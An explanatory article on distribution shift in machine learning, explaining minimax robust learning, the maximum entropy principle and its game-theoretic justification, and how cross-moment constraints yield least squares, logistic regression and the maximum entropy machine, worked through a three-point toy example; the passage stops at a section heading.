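# Distributionally robust learning with moment constraints and maximum entropy, compared with other ways of handling distribution shift

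## Training on one distribution and predicting on another

Distributionally robust learning is a part of machine learning and statistics that deals with predictors used on data that differ from their training data. In supervised learning, the usual setting, a program receives examples, each an input x (an email, an X-ray, a row of measurements) with its correct label y, and derives a predictor, a rule that labels new inputs. Textbook theory assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples, but in practice they often do not. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter trained on someone's work mailbox and then used on the same person's home computer. The filter will probably flag personal emails as spam, because the training mail contained hardly any.

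This difference between the training data and the data a predictor meets in use is called distribution shift. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, who edited *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), thought it probably affects every analysis of real-world data. One way to prepare for it is to judge a predictor by its worst performance over many distributions instead of its average performance on the training distribution.

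### Loss, risk and ordinary training

A probability distribution over pairs (x, y) assigns a probability to each combination of input and label. The expected value of a quantity, written E[·], is its average weighted by probability. A loss function ℓ(h(x), y) measures how bad the answer h(x) is when the true label is y. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Squared loss is (y − h(x))². Log loss, which applies to predictors that output probabilities, is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the label that occurred, so a confident mistake has a much larger loss than a hesitant one.

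The risk of a predictor h under a distribution P is its expected loss:

R_P(h) = E_P[ℓ(h(x), y)]

With 0-1 loss, this is simply the probability of an error. Nobody can compute it directly, because nobody knows P. What the learner has is a sample of n pairs, and the standard procedure, which Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, treats as one of two basic principles of learning, is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): choose the h with the smallest average loss on the sample,

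(1/n) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The theorems that justify ERM generally guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the average loss on the sample lies within ε of the risk under the distribution that generated it. The bound ε shrinks as the sample size n grows. The same predictor can have a different risk under another distribution, and the theorems do not apply to that risk.

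A toy problem that can be worked by hand shows how much the two can differ. The input x takes three values and the label y is −1 or +1.

| x | Training probability | Test probability | Chance that y = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| +1 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

We treat the training column as exact, as if it came from an unlimited sample, so any error comes from the shift and not from scarce data. The probability of each label given the input is the same in training and in use, and only the mix of inputs changes.

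Suppose a rule predicts −1 at x = −1, predicts +1 at x = +1, and tosses a coin at x = 0. A classifier that predicts the sign of a positive constant times x does this if it breaks ties at random. The rule's error probabilities at x = −1, 0 and +1 are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, so its risk is 0.30 in training and 0.44 on the test mix. The best possible rule here predicts +1 at x = 0 instead of tossing a coin. Its error probability there is 0.1, and its risk is 0.17 in training and 0.12 on the test mix. The same shift therefore raises the first rule's risk and lowers the second's. If the probability of each label given x stays the same, a rule's risk in use can be anywhere between its smallest and largest error probability at a single input. If those label probabilities also change, the risk can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

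One more number from the table will matter a good deal. The cross-moment E[yx] is the expected value of the label times the input. The average label is −0.6 at x = −1 and +0.6 at x = +1, and at x = 0 the product is zero whatever the label, so

E[yx] = 1/3 · (−1)(−0.6) + 1/3 · 0 + 1/3 · (1)(0.6) = 0.4.

### What changes and what stays

A joint distribution over inputs x and labels y factors as either p(x)p(y|x) or p(y)p(x|y). In the common kinds of shift, one factor changes while the other stays the same.

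In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs x changes but p(y|x) stays the same. Amos Storkey's chapter in the Quiñonero-Candela volume gives the example of predicting a person's risk of lung cancer in five years from their recent smoking. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk for someone with given habits. The toy problem is also an example of covariate shift.

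In label shift the class proportions change and p(x|y) stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August on chest X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease. In January it reports pneumonia in 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common but still looks the same on an X-ray. The true rate may well be above 5%, since a detector trained when the disease was rare will tend to classify doubtful cases as healthy. p(y|x) also changes, because a cough that meant little in August is much stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic.

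The relation between inputs and labels can also change while the distribution of inputs stays the same, which many authors call concept shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) associates it with classes that people define relative to some frame of reference. For example, the same flat at the same price may count as "high rent" in one year and ordinary rent five years later.

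Causal direction is a fair guide to which assumption suits a problem. Covariate shift is the natural guess when the inputs cause the label, as smoking causes cancer, and label shift is the natural guess when the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes its symptoms. A change in class proportions is not enough to identify label shift, because covariate shift can change them too. In the toy problem, for example, the share of +1 labels rises from 0.63 in training to 0.82 in use. Real shifts may also combine the two. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that neither assumption suffices on its own for common tasks, and studies shifts in which one change follows the other.

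### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Even if the learner knows the training distribution perfectly and sees plenty of unlabeled inputs from the place of use, no method can work out from these alone how labels depend on inputs there, and the toy problem shows why.

Suppose the unlabelled inputs −1, 0 and +1 now arrive in proportions 0.14, 0.45 and 0.41 (exactly 3/22, 10/22 and 9/22). Covariate shift could produce these proportions if the mix of inputs changed while the chances of a +1 label at each input stayed at 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. Label shift could produce exactly the same proportions if the share of +1 labels rose from 0.63 to 0.95 and the inputs within each class kept their old frequencies. The chances of a +1 label would then be 0.73, 0.99 and 0.98. The best prediction at x = −1 is therefore −1 under covariate shift and +1 under label shift, and no amount of unlabelled data can show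 which shift occurred.

| Rule | Risk if covariate shift | Risk if label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule in training (−1, +1, +1) | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Always predict +1 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove in general that, without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on the new distribution can be determined if and only if the assumptions about the shift, together with the training distribution and the new inputs, allow only one p(y|x). Their example uses two overlapping bell curves instead of three points. So any method that estimates the error correctly under covariate shift gets it wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

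Unlabelled inputs sometimes rule out an explanation for the shift. In the main test case, 0.8 of the inputs are at x = 0. Label shift alone could not produce this, because the share at 0 would be only 0.47 even if every label were +1.

Assuming covariate shift is not always enough either. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example on a line of closely spaced points. The training data occupy the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the test data occupy the even-numbered points, all with label 1. No point has two labels, so covariate shift holds. Simple threshold rules can barely distinguish the training inputs from the test inputs, yet the threshold rule that does best in training is wrong on nearly every test point. The general theorem uses two labelings that agree wherever there are training data and disagree on every test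 point. Any predictor's test error rates under the two labelings add up to 1, so under at least one of them it does no better than random guessing.

The construction needs test inputs that never occurred in training. If there are only three possible inputs and all of them were seen, the covariate shift assumption determines the answer. Data such as images or genomes, where hardly any input occurs twice, are much closer to Ben-David's case, and covariate shift must be combined with a further assumption that relates unseen inputs to seen ones.

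Earlier work by Ben-David and others partly addresses this problem by bounding the gap between training and test error. For any rule in a chosen class, the gap is at most d + λ. The term d measures how differently the two input distributions weight the regions where rules in the class disagree, and the learner can estimate it from unlabelled data. The term λ is the smallest sum of training and test error that any single rule in the class achieves, and estimating it requires test labels, which the learner lacks. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) continues this line, bounding test error by training error plus a measure of shift, in a setting that also allows for noisy labels.

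### Playing against the worst distribution

If several distributions are consistent with what one knows, one can refuse to bet on any of them. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the collection of candidates the ambiguity set (some papers say uncertainty set). Writing U for it, the minimax problem is

min over h of { max over P in U of E_P[ℓ(h(x), y)] }.

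This can be read as a game between a learner and an imaginary adversary. The learner picks a predictor h, and the adversary, who knows h, then picks the distribution in U that makes h's expected loss largest. The learner wants the h that makes this largest expected loss as small as possible.

The table of two rules above is already such a game, with U containing only the two explanations of the shift. The training rule has a worst-case risk of 0.15 and "always +1" has one of 0.24, so the learner keeps the training rule. Mixing the two rules at x = −1 does not help, because moving any probability to +1 raises the risk under covariate shift, which is already the larger of the two risks. If the shift was in fact label shift, the training rule errs 11% of the time, while "always +1" would have erred 5% of the time.

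The guarantee depends on which distributions U contains. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) describe two extremes in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. If U contains only the true distribution, the problem is ordinary optimisation under known probabilities. If U contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, the learner uses nothing from the data except which outcomes can occur. In the toy problem, this second U makes the learner toss a coin at every input, which guarantees an error rate of 0.5. The worst-case loss over U is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the loss in use only if U contains the true distribution.

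Kuhn and colleagues point to ambiguity aversion as a reason to prepare for the worst case rather than a typical one. Many people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls over one with an unknown mix, even when the unknown urn offers odds as good or better. This explains the criterion's appeal better than it justifies it. A more practical defence is that a learner without probabilities for the members of U cannot tell which case is typical. Whether protection against the worst case is worth the performance it sacrifices in other cases is an empirical question, and the answer varies by problem.

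The simplest of the four responses to compare is to train as usual, with ERM. Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, treat ERM as the case of the same game in which U contains only the sample and the class of rules is restricted to prevent overfitting. There is a strong argument for ERM under covariate shift, because a rule that is best at every input is best for every mix of inputs. In the toy problem, ERM over all possible rules finds that rule. But one can seldom learn the best prediction for each input separately. Farnia and Tse mention predicting a trait from three million genetic markers with three possible values each, which makes 3 to the power of 3,000,000 possible inputs.

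A second response is to give each training example an importance weight, the ratio of its test probability to its training probability, so that the weighted sample resembles the test data. This assumes covariate shift and some knowledge of the test inputs. In *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014) consider clinics whose patients differ in age and sex from those in the training set, and they let an adversary choose the weights.

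U can also be a ball containing every distribution within a chosen distance of the empirical distribution of the training data. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) treats this as the usual practice in machine learning. When the radius is zero, the ball contains only the empirical distribution, and the method reduces to ERM.

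The oldest robust approach constrains moments, the expected values of chosen functions of the data. In 1958 Herbert Scarf asked how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In classification, U contains every distribution that matches a few averages from the training sample. *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification* (2020) shows that the minimax predictor for such a set comes from the distribution in it with the greatest entropy. One can estimate a few averages well from modest data, even with millions of features. Kuhn and colleagues object that very different distributions can share the same moments, so U always contains some that ample data would have ruled out.

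The toy problem shows both sides of that argument. Suppose the learner keeps only the input frequencies and the average E[yx] = 0.4 from the table. The product yx is always zero at x = 0, so the adversary may choose any label probabilities there, and that input makes up 80% of the data in the main test case. The average also changes with the shift. Under the test mix E[yx] is 0.12, so a set that fixes it at 0.4 does not contain the test distribution.

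## Why maximum entropy is the cautious choice when only averages are known

Many distributions are consistent with what a learner knows if it knows only that E[yx] = 0.4. Write z for the product yx, which takes the values −1, 0 and +1. If z = 0 has probability s, then −1 must have probability 0.3 − s/2 and +1 must have probability 0.7 − s/2. Any s from 0 to 0.6 fits. The training distribution in the toy problem has s = 1/3, which gives −1, 0 and +1 probabilities of about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, but a learner who kept only the average cannot know that.

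In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a rule for such cases, the maximum entropy principle. As Williamson (2024) states it in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, one should draw inferences from the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that fit the evidence, because it is the least committal about whatever the evidence leaves open. Entropy here means Shannon entropy,

H(P) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

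with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when n outcomes are equally likely. Jaynes had statistical mechanics in mind. A physicist who knows only the average energy of a gas can apply the rule and recover the standard distribution over its states.

### The exponential solution

Suppose the evidence consists of several averages, E[t_j(z)] = τ_j. To maximise the entropy, give each average a Lagrange multiplier β_j, add a multiplier α for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, and look for a stationary point of

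−Σ p(z) log p(z) + α(Σ p(z) − 1) + Σ_j β_j (Σ p(z) t_j(z) − τ_j).

Setting the derivative with respect to each p(z) to zero gives −log p(z) − 1 + α + Σ_j β_j t_j(z) = 0, and therefore

p(z) = exp(Σ_j β_j t_j(z)) / K(β).

K(β), the sum of the exponentials over all outcomes, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Entropy is strictly concave, so this stationary point is the only maximum. The method can handle large problems because it has only one unknown multiplier per average, however many outcomes there are.

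In the toy problem the only condition left to solve is

(e^β − e^−β) / (e^β + 1 + e^−β) = 0.4,

which gives β = 0.64. The maximum-entropy probabilities of −1, 0 and +1 are 0.154, 0.292 and 0.554, quite close to the training distribution.

### Adding nothing to the constraints

Jaynes himself defended maximum entropy as the choice that assumes no information beyond the known averages. The gap between log n and a distribution's entropy measures how far the distribution is from uniform. The solution above has a gap of 0.12, while the distribution with probabilities 0.3, 0 and 0.7 has the same mean and a gap of 0.49. The second distribution also gives z = 0 probability zero, which a mean of 0.4 does not justify. The exponential form never excludes an outcome, since exponentials are always positive.

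Counting makes the same idea concrete. A run of 100 outcomes with an average of 0.4 might contain 15 of −1, 30 of 0 and 55 of +1, or 30 of −1 and 70 of +1. The first mix has roughly 700 trillion times as many orderings as the second. This supports the maximum-entropy answer only if we assume that all sequences are equally likely to begin with.

In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to justify entropy maximisation without relying on intuitions about information. They listed consistency requirements that any method of inference from averages ought to meet and argued that only entropy maximisation meets them. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, set out the requirements as five axioms. The result should be unique. Relabelling the outcomes should not matter. Treating separate subsets of outcomes through their own conditional distributions should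 give the same result as treating them all at once. Treating independent evidence about independent systems separately should give the same result as treating it jointly. Without any evidence, the result should be the uniform distribution.

The uniqueness claim has not held up well. Three years later, in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy"*, Johnson and Shore (1983) conceded that the original axioms do not suffice for discrete outcomes. They added an axiom that an earlier estimate should not change when new information agrees with it. In *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, Uffink (1995) judged the uniqueness proofs flawed or dependent on unreasonably strong assumptions. He showed that a family of rules based on Rényi entropies satisfies the requirements he considered reasonable.

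Jizba and Korbel confirm this. On their reading, the axioms allow one to maximise

(Σ p(z)^q)^(1/(1−q))

for any q > 0, with Shannon entropy as the limiting case q = 1. For the toy problem, q = 2 gives 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, which by coincidence is exactly the training distribution. They trace the disagreement to one step in the original proof. Shore and Johnson assumed that if the evidence about two systems mentions no interaction between them, the joint distribution must make them independent. Jizba and Korbel object that having no information about an interaction differs from knowing that there is none. Their example is a pair of quantum bits. For some values of one measured average, the Shannon solution predicts entanglement even though an unentangled state fits the same measurement.

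Requiring independence outright repairs the axioms, and independence is a sensible default for many purposes. But it is still a choice, so the axioms alone cannot justify preferring Shannon entropy to related entropies.

### A game against nature

Another defence of maximum entropy starts from what the learner stands to lose. Topsøe (1979) showed in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques* that the principle can be based on a game. Pfaffelhuber reached the idea independently, according to Topsøe's later paper *A Quantitative Theory of Cognition with Applications* (2014). Grünwald and Dawid (2004) give the fullest treatment in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*.

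The game is the one from the previous section, with log loss. The learner announces a probability q(z) for every outcome z, and the loss is −log q(z) when z occurs. The ambiguity set U contains every distribution with the known averages, and Grünwald and Dawid call the adversary Nature. The game can also be described as a coding problem. With base-2 logarithms, −log q(z) is essentially the length of the codeword for z in a code designed for q, so the learner is trying to keep messages short whatever the source is.

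Suppose the learner announces the maximum-entropy distribution p*. Because p* has an exponential form, the loss at outcome z is log K − βz, which here equals 1.23 − 0.64z. That is 1.87 if z = −1, 1.23 if z = 0 and 0.59 if z = +1. The loss is linear in z, so the expected loss depends on P only through the mean of z. Every distribution in U has mean 0.4 and therefore gives an expected loss of 0.975, which is also the entropy of p*.

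Every announcement other than p* has a higher worst-case expected log loss. If the true distribution is p*, only announcing p* gives the smallest expected loss, 0.975. Any other q has a higher expected loss against p*, so its worst case is also above 0.975. The distribution p* also has the greatest entropy in U, because the entropy of any P in U is the smallest expected loss achievable against P, which cannot exceed the 0.975 that p* achieves.

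A learner who announces the true training distribution, 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, has an expected loss of 0.970 if that guess is right, which is 0.005 lower than with p*. If the distribution is instead 0.3, 0 and 0.7, the loss is 1.044. Someone who has kept only the average therefore gives up very little by announcing p*.

Grünwald and Dawid point out that the learner may announce any distribution, even one with the wrong mean. The best announcement still lies in U.

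### Entropy for other losses

Log loss suits forecasters and code designers. Someone who has to name a single label, or predict a number, has a different loss, and Grünwald and Dawid define a matching entropy for each case. Let ℓ(z, a) be the loss of action a when the outcome is z, and L(P, a) its expected value under P. The generalised entropy is the smallest expected loss achievable when the distribution is known:

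H(P) = min over a of L(P, a).

For log loss the best action is to announce P, and H(P) is Shannon entropy. For 0-1 loss the best action is to guess the most probable outcome, and H(P) is 1 minus the probability of that outcome. For squared loss the best action is the mean, and H(P) is the variance. All three are zero when the outcome is certain, and all three are concave, because L(P, a) is linear in P for a fixed action a and a minimum of linear functions is concave.

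The table applies all three to the same evidence, a mean of 0.4 for z.

| Loss | Distribution of greatest generalised entropy (−1, 0, +1) | Minimax action | Guaranteed expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.154, 0.292, 0.554 | Announce these probabilities | 0.975 |
| 0-1 | 0.067, 0.467, 0.467 | Guess +1 with probability 2/3, otherwise 0 | 0.533 |
| Squared | 0.3, 0, 0.7 | Predict 0.4 | 0.84 |

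For squared loss, the distribution in the last row is the hardest to predict because it puts the outcomes as far from their mean as the constraint permits. This is the same distribution that seemed to assume too much when the aim was to add no information.

This view also makes Rényi entropies look less arbitrary. The Brier score, a common way to grade probability forecasts, is the squared distance between the announced probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for what happened and 0 for the rest. Its generalised entropy is 1 − Σ p(z)², which ranks distributions in the same order as the q = 2 member of Jizba and Korbel's family. The axioms could not decide between q = 2 and Shannon's entropy, but a forecaster who expects to be graded by the Brier score has a reason to use q = 2.

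### Why maximum entropy equals minimax risk

The straight-line argument for log loss depends on the exponential form, so the general result needs a different proof. A fairly short one exists if the number of outcomes is finite and the loss is bounded.

Let H* be the largest generalised entropy in U and P* a distribution that attains it. Such a P* exists if U is compact, meaning here that it includes its own boundary points. By the definition of entropy, every action has an expected loss of at least H* under P*, so the minimax risk is at least H*. To show that it equals H*, we still need to find an action whose expected loss is at most H* under every distribution in U.

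Take any P in U and mix a little of it into P*:

P_t = (1 − t)P* + tP, with t small.

This mixture belongs to U if U is convex. Let a_t be the best action against P_t. Its expected loss is H(P_t), which cannot exceed H*. Since expected loss is linear in the distribution,

(1 − t)·L(P*, a_t) + t·L(P, a_t) ≤ H*.

The term L(P*, a_t) is at least H*, so L(P, a_t) is at most H*. If the set of actions is compact and the loss is continuous, the actions a_t have a limit point a_0 as t shrinks to zero. This a_0 is a best action against P* and satisfies L(P, a_0) ≤ H*. When P* has only one best action, as with squared loss, a_0 is the same for every P, so it guarantees a loss of at most H* against all of U.

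With 0-1 loss, more than one guess can be optimal under P*. In the toy problem, the outcomes 0 and +1 both have probability 0.467 under P*, so either is a best guess. For each P, the argument gives a tied guess with low enough loss, but the guess may depend on P. Always guessing +1 has an error rate of 0.6 if s = 0.6, and always guessing 0 has an error rate of 1 if s = 0. The learner can avoid this problem by randomising. Guessing +1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3 gives an error probability of 2/3 − z/3 at outcome z, which averages 0.533 for every distribution in U. Without randomisation, the best guarantee is 0.6, so the equality with maximum entropy would fail.

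In general, random mixtures make the set of best actions against P* convex, and von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem then guarantees that one of these mixtures is minimax over all of U. Knowing P* is not enough to find that mixture. For a coin about which nothing is known, Grünwald and Dawid show that every way of guessing is a best action against the fair coin, but only guessing each side with probability 1/2 is minimax.

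The equality can also fail when U is not convex. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails and nobody knows which. Each possibility has zero entropy, but no guess can guarantee an error rate below one half. The equality returns once U also contains the mixtures of the two coins. Sets defined by averages are always convex, because a mixture of two distributions with mean 0.4 also has mean 0.4, but they may not be compact if the outcomes are unbounded. When z can be any real number and only its mean is known, its variance has no upper limit, so no distribution has the greatest variance and no prediction guarantees a finite squared loss. Grünwald and Dawid give theorems for infinite outcome spaces under extra conditions, chiefly that probability cannot escape to infinity within U.

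*The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) extends the result from probability distributions to density matrices, which are matrices whose eigenvalues are non-negative and sum to 1. They describe quantum states and, after scaling, tables of similarities between data points. The von Neumann entropy of such a matrix is the Shannon entropy of its eigenvalues. If the sets of matrices and actions are convex and compact, and the loss is continuous, linear in the matrix and convex in the action, then the matrix of greatest entropy is again Nature's best choice in a minimax game. The principle can be used, for example, to fill in missing entries in a similarity table.

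### The saddle point and its guarantee

Write a* for the minimax action. The pair (P*, a*) satisfies, for every P in U and every action a,

L(P, a*) ≤ L(P*, a*) ≤ L(P*, a).

Such a pair is a saddle point, meaning that Nature cannot raise the expected loss by changing P* alone, and the learner cannot lower it by changing a* alone. The middle quantity is H*, so the left-hand inequality guarantees that the expected loss of a* is at most H* if the true distribution lies in U. The learner can compute H* before any test data arrive.

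The guarantee is tighter for some losses than for others. Under squared loss, predicting 0.4 guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.84, but its expected loss under the training distribution is 0.51. For log loss and 0-1 loss in the toy problem, the guarantee is exact because the loss at each outcome is a straight line in z. Grünwald and Dawid prove more generally that if an action is optimal against some distribution in U, and its loss is a constant plus a weighted sum of the functions whose averages define U, then it is minimax and its expected loss is the same for every distribution in U.

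The weights in that sum measure how much each average affects the expected loss. In the toy problem, the expected log loss of p* is 1.23 minus 0.64 times the true mean of yx. Under the test mix that mean is 0.12, so the expected loss is 1.15 and the ceiling of 0.975 no longer applies. If the learner had known the new mean, it would have chosen a different p* with a correct but higher ceiling.

For classification the averages involve both inputs and labels, and the learner maximises the entropy of the label given the input.

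### Objections, and which of them the game answers

An old complaint about maximum entropy is that its answer depends on how one describes the outcomes. In the toy problem, z = 0 covers two cases, x = 0 with label −1 and x = 0 with label +1. Listing all six combinations of x and y leaves the probability of z = 0 at 0.292. If we consider labels at x = 0 uninformative and record the two cases as one, there are five outcomes. With the same mean, maximum entropy then gives z = 0 a probability of 0.179, even though only the description has changed.

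For continuous outcomes, entropy is defined only relative to a reference measure, so the answer depends on whether we measure a length or its logarithm. Grünwald and Dawid say that changing the reference changes the whole decision problem. The usual remedy is to choose a reference distribution explicitly and maximise entropy relative to it. The training distribution can be that reference. *Why maximize entropy?* uses a game in which the player receives the logarithm of the ratio of the announced probability to its reference value.

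The game interpretation removes part of this problem. Predicting z with squared loss gives 0.4 whether there are five cases or six, because the loss depends only on z. Under log loss, the number of outcomes still matters, but the task now determines the list, and a forecaster scored on five categories should give a different forecast from one scored on six. When nobody can say how the forecast will be scored, the choice of list remains arbitrary.

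A second objection is that a learner never observes an expected value, and usually writes a sample average into the constraint as if it were the true average. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, notes that there are several other ways to turn data into constraints and finds Jaynes's argument for the usual method unsatisfactory.

This applies fully to the game reading, because with an exact equality the true distribution will almost never lie in U. The game also suggests a remedy, which is to allow a range of means. With 1,000 training examples, the average of yx in the toy problem has a standard error of about 0.023. Allowing any mean between 0.35 and 0.45, a margin of a little over two standard errors, gives a set that very probably contains the true distribution. This set is still convex, so the theorem still holds. The guaranteed log loss rises from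 0.975 to 1.005, which seems acceptable for a guarantee that can actually apply, and the increase shrinks as data accumulate. The wider set protects only against sampling error, and the mean of yx under the test mix is still far outside the interval.

The conflict with Bayesian updating is harder to settle. Bayesians revise probabilities by conditioning, which means keeping the cases consistent with what they have learned and rescaling their probabilities. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, among others, argued that maximising entropy is incompatible with this. Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known illustration in 1981. Private Judy Benjamin has parachuted into an unknown part of a swamp that is half Red territory and half Blue. Each half contains a headquarters area and a second-company area, so each of the four areas has probability 1/4. She then learns by radio that if she is in Red territory,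 the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its headquarters area, and she receives no further information.

Most people feel that the message leaves the chance of being in Red territory at 1/2, since it concerns only where in Red she would be. Maximum entropy lowers that chance to 0.467, and it also lowers it for any other odds except even ones. If Judy knew in advance that such a message was coming, she could predict that her probability for Red would either fall or stay the same. This cannot happen to someone who updates by conditioning, because the average of their possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, must equal their present one.

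Defenders of the principle can reply that conditioning on the message is not possible with only four areas, because Judy would also need to know how likely headquarters was to send that message in each area. If the message was equally likely in Red and in Blue, conditioning keeps the chance that she is in Red at 1/2. To get 0.467, she would have to assume the message was about 1.14 times as likely in Blue. The reply is correct, but it doesn't explain why she should assume this when nothing in the message supports it.

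The game explains where 0.467 comes from. Suppose Judy must announce a probability for each of the four areas and will suffer log loss. If she keeps Red at 1/2, her expected loss is 1.26 if she is in Red and 1.39 if she is in Blue, because the message tells her which of the two Red areas is more likely. Lowering Red to 0.467 makes both losses 1.32, the lowest worst-case expected loss she can achieve. On this reading, 0.467 is a hedge and does not imply that the message was evidence against Red.

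This removes some of the strangeness but does not reconcile the hedge with conditioning. A minimax player assumes Nature can choose again whenever the ambiguity set changes, and those choices need not have the consistency over time that conditioning requires. Grünwald and Dawid acknowledge that the incompatibility extends to generalised entropy, and quote a referee's remark that they had "spread it to a new level of abstraction and generality". They also decline to argue for the minimax criterion itself, so the theorem gives a reason to maximise entropy only to people who already want protection against the worst case.

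In the game interpretation, the least committal distribution depends on the loss. Suppose Judy only has to say whether she is in Red or Blue territory, with 0-1 loss. The distributions with the greatest generalised entropy are now those that give the two territories equal probability, and the minimax action is to toss a coin, which guarantees an error rate of 1/2. If she instead reuses her hedge from the four-area game, which gives Blue 0.533 and Red 0.467, she will say Blue every time and always be wrong in Red territory. The solution for one loss need not protect her under another, so the learner has to choose the loss before maximising entropy.

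## Classifiers built from cross-moment constraints

In the games described so far, the learner predicted an outcome without seeing anything first. A classifier sees the input x before it predicts the label y. The smallest loss it can expect under a known distribution P is the conditional entropy,

H(Y|X) = Σ P(x) · H(Y | X = x),

which averages the generalised entropy of the label over the inputs. With 0-1 loss this is the error rate of the best possible classifier, 0.17 for the training distribution in the toy problem. The minimax theorem carries over, so the learner should look for the distribution in the ambiguity set with the greatest conditional entropy and respond to that one.

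The search can be very large because its unknowns are the label probabilities at every possible input. Farnia and Tse choose an ambiguity set that splits the search into one small problem per input.

### Fixing the inputs and constraining the cross-moments

Their set contains every distribution whose inputs have exactly the same frequencies as the training inputs and whose cross-moments E[θ(Y)X], one for each input feature, lie within ε of their values in the training sample. The function θ turns the label into a number, for example 1 for the label +1 and 0 for the label −1. With this coding and fixed input frequencies, E[θ(Y)X] carries the same information as the moment E[yx] used earlier.

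In the toy problem with ε = 0, the set contains every distribution with a third of the inputs at each value of x and E[yx] = 0.4.

To maximise the conditional entropy over this set, give each cross-moment a multiplier, and collect the multipliers in a vector a. For a given a, the quantity to maximise is

Σ P(x) · { H(Y | X = x) + (a·x) · E[θ(Y) | X = x] } − a·m,

where m is the vector of training cross-moments. Nothing in the sum now links one input to another, so each input has its own small maximisation over label distributions. Its solution depends only on the number z = a·x. Write

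F(z) = max over label distributions of { H(Y) + z · E[θ(Y)] }.

For any a, the total is at least as large as the conditional entropy of every distribution in the set, because the multiplier terms cancel when the constraints hold. Farnia and Tse prove that the smallest such total equals the greatest conditional entropy:

max H(Y|X) = min over a of the training average of F(a·x) − θ(y)(a·x).

The right-hand side is the dual problem. It is ordinary training of a linear model, which finds the weights a that minimize the average loss over the training examples. There is one weight per feature, or one per feature per class if there are more than two classes, so the three million genetic markers in the earlier example need only three million weights.

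### Least squares, logistic regression and the maximum entropy machine

The loss that the learner cares about determines F, and F determines the method.

| Loss | F(z) | Resulting method | Toy prediction at x = −1, 0, +1 | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | z²/4 + constant | Least squares | −0.6, 0, 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Log | log(1 + e^z) | Logistic regression | Probability of +1: 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.565 |
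| 0-1 | max{0, (1 + z)/2, z} | Maximum entropy machine | Probability of answering +1: 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.30 |

For squared loss, θ(y) is y and the entropy is the variance. Variance can grow without limit, so Farnia and Tse also cap the average of y². Writing z as 2b·x turns the training loss into (y − b·x)² plus terms that do not depend on b, so minimizing it over b is least squares. For log loss, the same steps give logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the features through a curve running from 0 to 1. Adam Berger and colleagues had already found this connection in 1996, in work on language processing.

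So two of the most common methods in statistics are already minimax predictors. The solution takes a linear form because the constraints involve only cross-moments with the features, even though the minimax argument does not restrict the learner to linear models.

The 0-1 case gives something new. If the label is +1 with probability p, the entropy is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The function to maximise therefore consists of two straight pieces that meet at p = 1/2, and its maximum must be at p = 0, 1/2 or 1. The three values there are 0, (1 + z)/2 and z. In terms of the margin m = y(a·x), which is positive when the weighted sum has the same sign as the label, the training loss becomes

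max{0, (1 − m)/2, −m}.

Farnia and Tse call this the minimax hinge loss. The support vector machine (SVM), a widely used linear classifier, minimises the ordinary hinge loss max{0, 1 − m}. The minimax hinge loss is half of that for margins m of −1 or more. Below −1 it rises as steeply as the ordinary hinge loss, so confident mistakes weigh more heavily relative to smaller errors.

After finding its weights a, the maximum entropy machine predicts +1 with probability (1 + a·x)/2, clipped to [0, 1]. In the toy problem, the average loss is 0.5 − 0.2a until a = 1, where it reaches 0.30, and then it rises. With a = 1, the rule predicts the sign of x at x = −1 and x = +1 and chooses a label at random, with equal probability, at x = 0. Its error probability on an example is (1 − yx)/2, which is 0 if the label agrees with x, 1 if it disagrees, and 1/2 at x = 0. The expected error is therefore (1 −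 E[yx])/2, which is 0.30 for every distribution in the set.

Finding the linear rule with the fewest training errors is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The maximum entropy machine is easy to train because it instead minimises a worst-case error rate and allows randomised answers, which both help to make the problem convex.

### A wider interval is a penalty on the weights

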